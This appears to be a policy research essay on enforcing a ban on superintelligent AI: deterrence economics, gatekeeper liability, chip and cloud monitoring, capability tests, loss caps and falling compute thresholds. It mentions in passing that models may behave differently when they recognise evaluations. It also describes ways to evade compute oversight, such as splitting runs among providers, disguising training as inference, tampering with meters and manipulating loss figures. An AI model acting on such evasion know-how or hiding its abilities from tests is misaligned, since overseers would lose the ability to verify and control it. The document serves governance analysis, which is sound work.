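The FBI, which investigates breaches of laws that bind everyone, has a 2026 budget of $10.6 billion and 34,442 positions, including 12,902 agents, according to the Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Budget Request at a Glance*. Its budget is 45 times that of BIS, but it comes to only about $31 per US resident and also pays for counter-terrorism and counter-intelligence. Adding one more universal crime to the FBI's work might cost very little, because taxpayers already fund its agents, laboratories and field offices. A new inspectorate for chips would have to build most of that from scratch.

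An agency can be short of staff even if it has few companies to watch. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has argued that its investigators face more cases and leads than they can handle, according to Torres Trade Law. The 2027 budget request would raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million.

Roll Call reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress the new agents would pay for themselves through fines. That might be true of export controls, because many companies break them. A successful prohibition on catastrophic AI would bring in no fines, so its inspectors would look like a waste of money even though they were succeeding.

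### When the gain exceeds any penalty

A government could try to save money on inspectors by threatening severe punishment. In Becker's model, people commit an offence if they expect to do better by it than by using their time and money in other ways. For someone indifferent to risk, the law deters if

p × f > G,

where p is the probability of conviction, f is the penalty expressed in money, and G is the gain over the best lawful alternative. If the gain is $1,000 and the police catch one offender in fifty, the penalty has to exceed $50,000.

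Halving the probability of conviction, p, and doubling the punishment, f, leaves their product unchanged and saves money on police. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy in the model is therefore to catch very few of them and punish those extremely harshly. Becker saw limits to this, since juries may refuse to convict when punishment is very harsh, and offenders generally seem to respond more to the chance of conviction than to its severity.

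The United States is trying to raise both the penalties for export violations and the chance of catching violators. In his July testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) called earlier penalties "anemic". Penalties are now higher, and pending bills could raise fines further, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026). The additional agents in the budget request would make violators more likely to be caught.

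The condition is much harder to meet for a developer that expects an enormous gain. The federal testing bill, S. 2938, would fine violators at least $1 million a day. At that minimum, a year of violation costs $365 million, which would not deter a company that expected to make $10 billion, even if it was certain to be caught. The "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders–Casar bill is more severe, but a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so no financial penalty would be large enough to deter a company worth $500 billion that expected superintelligence to bring it $2 trillion.

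Confiscating the system helps, because a convicted company then loses the gain as well as paying the penalty. The law now deters if

p × f > (1 − p) × G.

With the same invented figures, the probability of conviction has to exceed 80%. Few criminal laws come close to that. Catching the company in time also has to be this likely, because the prospect of a later conviction has no deterrent effect if the finished system would make its owner too powerful to prosecute.

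In Becker's framework, the number of offences society should tolerate depends on what it costs to prevent them. For burglary, that number is above zero, because eliminating the last few burglaries would cost more than the burglaries themselves do. If a single offence could kill millions of people, that number is effectively zero, so the money has to go into prevention, as it does with plutonium, and prevention is much easier when officials know in advance where to look.

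Threats of punishment may work better on employees than on their company. An engineer might get a small share of the gain but would face the same 20 years in prison as the founder. A giant training run needs many such people, and any one of them could report it to the police. Members of a small group of committed believers would be less likely to report each other. A developer who thought the system was safe and lawful would not expect to be punished.

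### Making suppliers liable

If penalties cannot deter the offender, lawmakers can put pressure on someone whose help the offender needs. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, analysed when the law should hold third parties liable for misconduct that they could prevent by withholding their cooperation. The examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists the four conditions that Kraakman proposed:

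- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters it.
- Third parties lack enough reason of their own to prevent it.
- They can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else is selling.
- The law can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent customers.

A project to build superintelligence meets the condition about serious misconduct if the danger is as great as the prohibition's supporters believe. Fines on the developer should be enough for an ordinary breach of a reporting rule.

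Chip sellers and cloud providers also have little reason of their own to refuse business. Gatekeepers usually do not profit from the misconduct they could prevent, as Laidlaw (2010) observes in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, but a chip seller profits from every sale, including the illegal ones. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so each of these cloud providers would lose revenue and damage its own investment by cutting off the laboratory it backs.

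Political pressure can change a seller's incentives without a new law. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it was expanding its export-control and national security programmes, in the week that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify before Congress (Dille 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the company wanted to avoid stricter measures.

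Chip sellers and cloud providers differ most in how reliably they can prevent violations. A chip seller loses control over a buyer once the chips are delivered, while a cloud provider has no control over a developer with its own data centre. Making both liable covers more routes to computing power than choosing one. US export rules have moved in that direction. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a 16 November rule that extends controls to some foreign data-centre activities in which customers use computing power remotely.

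Enforcing a ban through gatekeepers can also push people to find ways around them. Zittrain describes how file sharing moved to peer-to-peer networks, which often had no central website or service that a court could shut down. AI developers can't do without chips as easily, but they could split a training run among many small suppliers, none of which would see enough of it to refuse.

The cost of detection depends on what the gatekeeper has to detect. Kraakman distinguished "bouncers", who turn people away on simple grounds, from "chaperones", who monitor a client through a long relationship. A chip seller can act as a bouncer by checking a buyer's identity and address. A cloud provider is better placed to be a chaperone, and it already measures usage for billing. Both could help enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but they can't easily tell whether a customer's model has a forbidden capability,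 so making them liable suits an input rule much better than a capability ban.

Before Congress changed the law in 1996, court rulings made it safest for online services to look at as little as possible of the content they carried. In 1991 a court found the online service CompuServe not liable for an allegedly defamatory newsletter, because it had no reason to know what the newsletter contained. In 1995 another court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, with heavier responsibilities, because Prodigy screened its message boards for objectionable material. A cloud provider liable only for what it knew would have the same reason not to ask about its customers' models.

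Strict liability applies regardless of what a supplier knows, so suppliers gain nothing by staying ignorant, but it encourages them to refuse any customer who looks risky. A small biology laboratory that needed a large amount of computing might lose its account because investigating it would cost the supplier more than its business was worth. That loss belongs in B, although it does not appear in any agency's budget. Lawful exporters already face a version of this cost. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) discusses how to keep their compliance burden manageable while the Commerce Department emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry.

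Large companies have one advantage over the accountants and lawyers in Kraakman's examples, which is that they are harder to replace. A client who dislikes an auditor's verdict can hire another auditor, which weakens the auditor's independence. According to *The New Gatekeepers*, a Virginia Law Review article by Rory Van Loo, regulators increasingly require companies that other businesses depend on to police those businesses. Facebook, for example, has to police app developers. A big cloud provider has that kind of power over a start-up. It has less over OpenAI or Anthropic, whose orders are so large that the provider may be just as dependent on them. Van Loo also warns that companies given this role can exercise authority over others without the public procedures and court review that constrain a government agency.

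### Few targets, with a lot to lose

An input rule is cheap to supervise because it covers only a few companies, but their small number also makes it easier for them to resist the rule. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that small groups organise more easily than large ones because each member has enough at stake to justify the effort. In 1971 George Stigler argued that industries often obtain the regulation they want, a problem now known as regulatory capture. Five chip owners can agree on a lobbying position far more easily than the millions of people who would benefit from the rule, most of whom will never read it.

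Nvidia's revenue was about $130 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, so it took in as much as BIS's entire 2026 budget roughly every sixteen hours. The company can easily outbid the government for the engineers who understand its chips.

The regulated companies also supply much of the expertise officials rely on. The paper on governing compute by Sastry and colleagues had 19 authors, five of them OpenAI employees. That doesn't discredit the paper, which warns that compute controls could concentrate power. But a regulator that wanted equally detailed advice from people unconnected to the industry would have few to choose from.

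Capture is difficult to prove from the outside. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reports that some former Commerce Department officials allege the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, and that they also describe "chaos" and micromanagement. If their account is accurate, either disorganisation or industry influence could explain the inaction. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule on remote computing as the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang. Publicity can evidently help to get a rule issued, but an agency cannot rely on a scandal to prompt each rule it needs.

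Metcalf and Weisbach thought a carbon price was clearly cheaper to collect upstream, yet every scheme operating when they wrote charged large factories and power stations instead. They suggest governments may have chosen this approach because it let politicians give free permits to industries that might otherwise have blocked the law. Each new source that a carbon tax covers also adds another group with a reason to fight the tax.

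The laboratories that could build superintelligence would lobby against a universal capability ban as hard as against a FLOP limit, and their investors and customers might join them. But a short, flat prohibition gives them fewer occasions to lobby after it passes. An input rule needs regular decisions about thresholds, licences and exempt uses, and the companies will have experts present for every one. A capability ban loses this advantage if officials have to decide case by case which systems it covers.

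Chokepoint companies are useful to regulate because nobody can replace them, but this also makes them hard to punish. Becker's model includes the harm that punishment does to the rest of society. A fine does almost none, because someone else receives the money, but closing a chokepoint company would hurt all its lawful customers. A government that shut down a cloud provider over one illegal training run might also shut down hospitals and banks that stored their records there. The company knows this, so the threat of closure is not very credible. Prosecuting its executives, or putting the company under a court-appointed manager, would do less damage to its customers.

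Exemptions are more dangerous when a prohibition regulates few actors. If an insurer persuaded Congress to exempt its claims software from a universal ban, the risk of catastrophe would barely change. But the five largest owners of AI compute held an average of about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Exempting any one of them would leave enough chips outside the rule for many training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

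## What inspectors can observe: chips, workloads and capabilities

Whether officials catch a breach in time depends on what inspectors can observe. Anyone can see a data-centre building from the road. Other possible evidence includes the chips inside, the kind of work the chips do, the total FLOP that goes into a model, and what the finished model can do.

| What to observe | Who holds the evidence | When it appears | Likely error |
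|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power | Grid companies, planning offices, satellite operators | Months or years before training | Missing small sites, or mistaking other computing for AI |
| Chips | Makers, resellers and owners | At manufacture and sale | Losing track of chips after the first sale |
| Type of workload | Cloud companies and data-centre operators | During the run | False alarms, or training disguised as something else |
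| Total training FLOP | The developer, and partly its cloud company | During the run | Runs split among suppliers, or stages left out |
| Capability | Whoever has the model and tests it | After training, sometimes long after | Understating what the model can do |

Evidence lower in the table relates more directly to the danger a prohibition is meant to prevent, but it becomes available later and fewer people have it.

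### Buildings and electricity

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed methods of monitoring and controlling AI hardware and rates their readiness from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It rates power monitoring "currently deployable" for coarse detection. Grid companies already meter large sites, and infrared images can reveal heat from an undeclared data centre. But power readings don't show what the computing is for, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often they would raise false alarms.

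Inspectors can find only large sites by their electricity use. BLOOM, a language model that an international research project released in 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is less than a large supermarket typically draws. Inspectors can start from a map of power connections when looking for runs of 10^26 FLOP, but they have to track chips to find runs the size of BLOOM's.

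### The sixteen-chip limit

The most fully worked-out scheme for tracking chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Besides restricting research into better training methods, the treaty would set these limits:

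- It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need neither.
- For further training of models that already exist, the prohibition would begin at 10^23 FLOP.
- Nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility.

These limits are low enough that training DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) or OpenAI's open-weights model gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP) would be illegal. Scher and colleagues chose cautious numbers because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and they describe the numbers as guesses that negotiators should revise.

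The chip limit is there so that inspectors can enforce the FLOP limits without watching every computer. At 40% of its rated speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. In a year, 16 of them can therefore perform

16 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP,

about two-thirds of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. At that rate, someone with 16 unmonitored chips would need five years to reach the prohibited level. Using 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast on an H100, would cut that to two and a half years, since the draft counts every operation whatever its precision.

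The chip limit does much less to enforce the other thresholds. The same 16 chips would pass 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and could reach twenty times that within a year. The owner would be breaking the treaty by not asking for approval, but no inspector would be in a position to notice. No one would notice either if the owner spent six months retraining a published model and crossed the 10^23 FLOP limit.

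Five owners with 16 chips each could also work together and reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, on hardware that cost about $2.5 million at 2025 prices, if distance caused no loss of efficiency. The draft addresses this by treating chips as one cluster if they share a building, have a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work on the same job. An inspector can check the building and perhaps the connection. It is much harder to establish whether five distant offices are working on the same job, since their computers may communicate only rarely. In INTELLECT-1, a training run that Ansari cites, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

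### Who owns seventeen chips

Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s, high enough to leave ordinary people alone. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and hardly any individual owns them. But H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a university department, hospital or trading firm would exceed the limit with its third server. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called only for reports, and only on clusters above 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at the speed MIRI uses for its definition, or some 6,000 times MIRI's limit.

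Nobody has a list of the owners the limit would cover. At the start of 2026, owners outside the largest five held more than 4 million H100-equivalents. If they averaged 1,000 each, there would be about 4,000 of them, and if they averaged 100, about 40,000. Both averages are guesses, though 1,000 may be closer because large buyers such as CoreWeave and xAI hold much of the remainder. Either way, the limit would cover hundreds or thousands of times as many organisations as the 12 developers that Epoch AI has listed with models above 10^25 FLOP.

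The draft might also cover some odd cases, such as gaming cafés. It sets a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes as well as a speed limit, and its definition of an AI chip can include hardware that people could repurpose for AI. A café with sixty computers, each with a 24-gigabyte graphics card, would have 1,440 gigabytes in one building.

Most of these owners would need supervision only temporarily, because the draft would consolidate chips into monitored facilities. A hospital, for example, could move its three servers to a commercial data centre and would then have nothing for inspectors to visit. Officials would need to find thousands of owners once, then monitor a smaller number of buildings indefinitely. The search would have to be thorough and would cost more than the monitoring.

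### Finding chips that somebody has already sold

Some proposals would track only new chips, on the theory that rising production will soon dwarf the existing stock. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If officials found 99% of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in early 2026, they would miss 150,000. Anyone who gathered those in one place could reach Scher and colleagues' own limit of 10^24 FLOP in under five hours.

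The draft therefore has intelligence agencies and police combine several kinds of evidence:

- records of who bought chips and where they went
- compulsory reports from owners
- electricity use
- public sources
- challenge inspections, in which one country demands to see a site in another
- whistleblowers

Sales records should work well for tracing chips bought directly from Nvidia, but badly for chips that have passed through resellers. Electricity use can help inspectors find a large hidden site, but 16 H100-equivalents draw only about 18 kilowatts at OpenAI's ratio of computing to power, about as much as two home car chargers. Inspectors' best chance of finding twenty chips in the back room of an office may be a report from an employee.

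Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, since China would assume that the United States was hiding chips and the United States would assume the same of China. Challenge inspections address this suspicion, but in the draft they need approval from a council that initially consists of those two countries and acts only by consensus. Each country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, leaving the other to rely on its spies and satellites.

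Once officials have found a chip, they can check that it stays in roughly the same place. In the method that Ansari considers closest to ready, a server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A few dozen servers around the world could do the timing, and one estimate puts the cost below $1 million over several years. This could show that a chip sold to Malaysia has left the region, but not which building it is in. The method also requires software on the chip, and Scher and colleagues point out that an owner could decline to install the update. If a registered chip stopped replying, however, inspectors would at least have a reason to visit.

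### What the chips are doing

Under the draft, it would be legal to own chips in a monitored facility and to run existing models on them. Inspectors would have to make sure that nobody was using the chips to train new models. Scher and colleagues expect this to require continuing physical access to the chips at first, and hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some visits.

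Ansari reports that programs trained to recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity were 95% accurate across ten types of model. The operators in those tests were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the method on operators who disguise their work.

Software that classifies computing jobs can raise many false alarms even when nobody tries to fool it. Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 large jobs, of which ten are undeclared training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of jobs of either kind. It would catch nine or ten of the runs and wrongly flag about 500 other jobs. Inspectors could follow up 500 alarms but not 5% of everything that runs on the world's computers, so the method works much better if a rule has already limited the search to large jobs.

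Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training a model and running it. During this stage, the model spends much of its time generating answers for software to grade, which looks much like serving customers to an outside observer. Ansari expects training and use to become harder to tell apart.

### Checking the customers of cloud companies

Ansari counts cloud companies' billing records among the monitoring methods that can be deployed now. Their main gap is that each company sees only its own customers.

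Identity checks on customers, known in banking as "know your customer" rules, would connect a cloud bill to a real person or company, but they are less established. Biden's executive order called for US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report when those customers trained large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The November 2026 export rule on remote computing probably gives some cloud companies a new reason to identify their foreign customers, but that is narrower than a general duty to check everyone who rents a lot of chips. Ansari rates such checks as feasible in the near term and sees little technical difficulty for any one provider.

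A customer could hide a training run by splitting it among many providers, much as money launderers split large deposits into amounts too small for banks to report. According to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, someone could have passed off BLOOM's training as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each, the level at which MIRI's monitoring would begin. To detect this, cloud companies would have to share information about customers, but they compete with one another and must obey privacy laws. Under a less intrusive proposal, each provider would count a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total neared a legal threshold, without looking at any code or data. That would catch a customer who splits a run into small jobs at one provider, but not one who spreads the jobs over twenty.

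### Counting the FLOP

If chips reliably counted their own operations, inspectors would not have to rely on anybody's records. The H100 already has counters that record operations, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. One proposed replacement would spread thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip works and that only a licensing authority can renew. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100, but nobody has built a working prototype.

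In the estimate Ansari uses, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and the new chips would need another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, metering would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, and older chips would still have no meters. The review's main finding is that methods that work today, such as inspections, billing records and export controls, mostly suit a government regulating its own companies. Rival states that don't trust each other would need on-chip meters, mathematical proofs of how a developer trained a model, or remote off-switches, all of which still require research.

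A meter in a hostile country would also have to withstand tampering by its owner. Ansari thinks absolute protection is the wrong goal. A well-equipped state laboratory could probably defeat the security on one chip, but doing that thousands of times would be slow and expensive, and inspectors who opened a sample of chips could find traces of tampering. A back door inserted at the factory would be worse, because every chip in the production run would have it.

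Until meters exist, the best record of training FLOP is the developer's own. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log all the computing it uses. For every research job, the log would record who ran it, when, on which chips, and with what code and data. Entries for models in use would also note whether the output feeds back into training. The company would sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't, and publish each group's share of the computing, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the figures. Each report would also describe about 30 projects that the company had labelled harmless, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computing they used.

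Dean and Larsen designed these logs to show whether a company has slowed down, for example by cutting its research on capabilities from about two-thirds of its computing to a fifth. They concede that a company could cheat the basic version by doing forbidden work on computers it leaves out of the log, or by filing capability research under safety. They estimate that additional auditing could keep the error at about 6% even if the company had strong reasons to cheat.

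An error of 6% is small compared with a cut from two-thirds to a fifth, but it could be large enough to hide a banned training run. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. With a 6% error, auditors might overlook roughly 100,000 of those, which could perform 3 × 10^26 FLOP in ninety days, three times the threshold in California's law. An auditor looking for a forbidden run would have to trace particular models back through the log, job by job, instead of checking the totals.

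### Testing what a model can do

Inspectors can't assess capabilities until there is a model to test, so Scher and colleagues want development to stop well before models become dangerous. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that once merely running a model could cause a catastrophe, officials would have to control its use as well as its training.

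Tests are also better at proving that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because a model that fails to design a working cyberattack might succeed if the testers tried harder. Ansari notes that letting a model reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best, can change how dangerous it is without further training. A test that allows an hour per task is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do for a user who is willing to pay for a month.

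Some tests stop distinguishing between models once scores approach the maximum. *Understanding AI*, a newsletter, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that was once a standard measure. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, but about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A model far more capable than GPT-4.1 would get almost the same score. Officials enforcing a ban on superhuman systems would need tests hard enough to distinguish those systems from the best human experts, and they would have to keep writing new ones.

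A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI's Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluations and training, and current methods of auditing their behaviour to work less well. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, judged in 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expected. Rules triggered by capability depend on accurate tests, and most of the errors described here would make a forbidden model look legal.

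### Pretraining loss as a speed limit

A measure that is available during training and still reflects what the model has learned would avoid some of these problems. Pachocki (2026) proposed one on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. As a language model reads a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.9 means a perplexity of about 2.5, as if the model were choosing each time among two or three equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and a developer can track it during training.

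Pachocki published this figure for 13 OpenAI models, measured on some of the company's own code that was kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times faster. Pachocki forecasts that further transformative abilities will arrive at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim, 2026). GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.876. Falling from there to 0.70 would take eight years at the old rate and a little more than one at the new rate.

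Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's loss curve and several pairs of models that a loss limit would have misclassified. The Japanese news report *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists the OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
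| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*), which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

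These examples reflect a wider pattern. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. Among open-weights reasoning models with the same loss, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weights frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. An actual cap could slow progress even less, because companies would put more effort into everything it left out.

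Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Because the model gives Z a probability of zero, the first Z in the test makes its loss infinite, however capable it is otherwise. Any auditor would spot that trick, but subtler ones might involve the training data or the way software divides text into tokens. Auditors would have to read the company's code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out what the company had hidden.

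Loss figures from different companies aren't comparable even when everyone is honest. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company's software divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,300, the first model's loss is 0.90 per token and the second's is 0.69, a figure inside Pachocki's window. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this discrepancy. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test.

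Kaplan's third objection is the one most directly about safety. A cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to teach models to pursue the wrong aims. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

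Pachocki had acknowledged that loss misses progress outside pretraining, and proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan suggests measuring the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first two have the same weaknesses as capability tests, since they require a finished model that tries its best. The third depends largely on the company's internal records.

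Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a loss limit with a credible referee, because it would slow development somewhat and companies could tighten the standard later. The referee would supervise only a handful of laboratories, but far more closely than a chip inspector supervises a data centre. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that post-training alone would be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a company could build one without any change in the model's loss.

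## How cheaper training takes capable models below the threshold

A limit on training FLOP has much the same weakness as a limit on loss, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same compute. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Researchers usually measure it by working out how little compute a newer method needs to match something an older model could do. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet with 1/44 of the training FLOP, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

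If the requirement keeps shrinking by the same factor every year, then

C(t) = C0 / g^t,

where C0 is the compute a capability needs now, g is the yearly gain, and C(t) is the compute it will need after t years. The time until the requirement drops to some lower level C is

t = ln(C0 / C) ÷ ln(g).

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^24 in about 2.6 years. The first figure is the threshold in California's law, and the second is the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites a range of two to six times a year. The same fall would take 4.2 years at threefold a year and 6.6 years at twofold.

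### How solid the yearly gain is

Models from different years are difficult to compare because they were rarely tested on the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues addressed this by fitting a single scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On this scale, a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, rising from close to zero when capability is far below the difficulty to close to 100% when it is far above. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which they admit is not really true.

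The measured gain also depends on how difficult the target is. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that Hernandez and Brown's estimate could vary by around a factor of ten between an easy target and a difficult one. Older methods need somewhat more compute than newer ones to reach an easy target, but may need vastly more to reach a difficult one. Superintelligence is a very difficult target, so a gain measured on easier tasks could understate how fast the compute needed to build it is falling.

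Other evidence suggests that small developers gain less than the average. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a technique saves about 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. Some of the methods behind the sixfold figure might therefore barely help someone trying to reproduce a frontier capability with 10^24 FLOP. Secrecy also holds newcomers back. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the largest developers employ many talented researchers and may keep their advances to themselves.

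The gain may also be rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If better training methods accounted for the whole speed-up, the fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP would take 1.3 years instead of 2.6. Some of the speed-up may have come from more computing instead, but outsiders can't tell how much because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

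### From FLOP to organisations

An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. The costs below assume a rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, roughly what specialised cloud companies charged in 2025.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for a 100-day run | Rental cost | Years until a capability that needs 10^26 now needs only this, at sixfold | The same, at threefold |
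|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | $140–210 million | 0 | 0 |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | $14–21 million | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 10^24 | 290 | $1.4–2.1 million | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 10^23 | 29 | $140,000–210,000 | 3.9 | 6.3 |

Nobody has counted the organisations that could pay these sums, but corporate research budgets give a rough idea. About 2,500 companies worldwide spend at least $50 million a year on research and development, and a couple of hundred spend more than $1 billion. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 14% to 21% of a $1 billion budget, so perhaps a few hundred companies and some governments could afford one. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 4% of a $50 million budget. All 2,500 companies could afford that, and so could many universities, public agencies, start-ups and rich individuals, so the total is probably in the tens of thousands.

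These estimates leave out staff, data and failed attempts, which can cost more than the final run. They also cover only money, and far fewer than tens of thousands of organisations employ people who could reproduce a frontier model. Published methods and AI assistants make this lack of expertise less of an obstacle every year.

The price of 10^26 FLOP falls only as computing gets cheaper, so better training methods don't make it easier to break a rule with a fixed FLOP threshold. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that AI chips' performance per dollar doubles about every two years. The price of a given *capability* falls with both cheaper computing and better methods, by about 8.5-fold a year if methods improve sixfold a year. After four years at those rates, a run of 10^26 FLOP would still cost $35 million to $52 million, but a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would cost $27,000 to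 $41,000.

So the number of people able to exceed the FLOP threshold would grow slowly, even as vastly more people became able to build the kind of model the rule was meant to prevent. Officials who checked only FLOP could report nearly perfect compliance throughout.

### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took considerably less, which suggests that capable models have already begun to fall below the threshold. According to backslashN, an Anthropic employee then clarified that the figure includes post-training, so the company had not left reinforcement learning out of the count. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years and that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan still described compute as perhaps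 the most important resource for AI research.

backslashN worried about the effect on Plan A, a proposal that would require developers to publish their advances in training methods. Publication would be safe only while officials monitored every cluster large enough to exploit those advances, and backslashN thinks unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to be dangerous, or may soon be. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, drew the narrower conclusion that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

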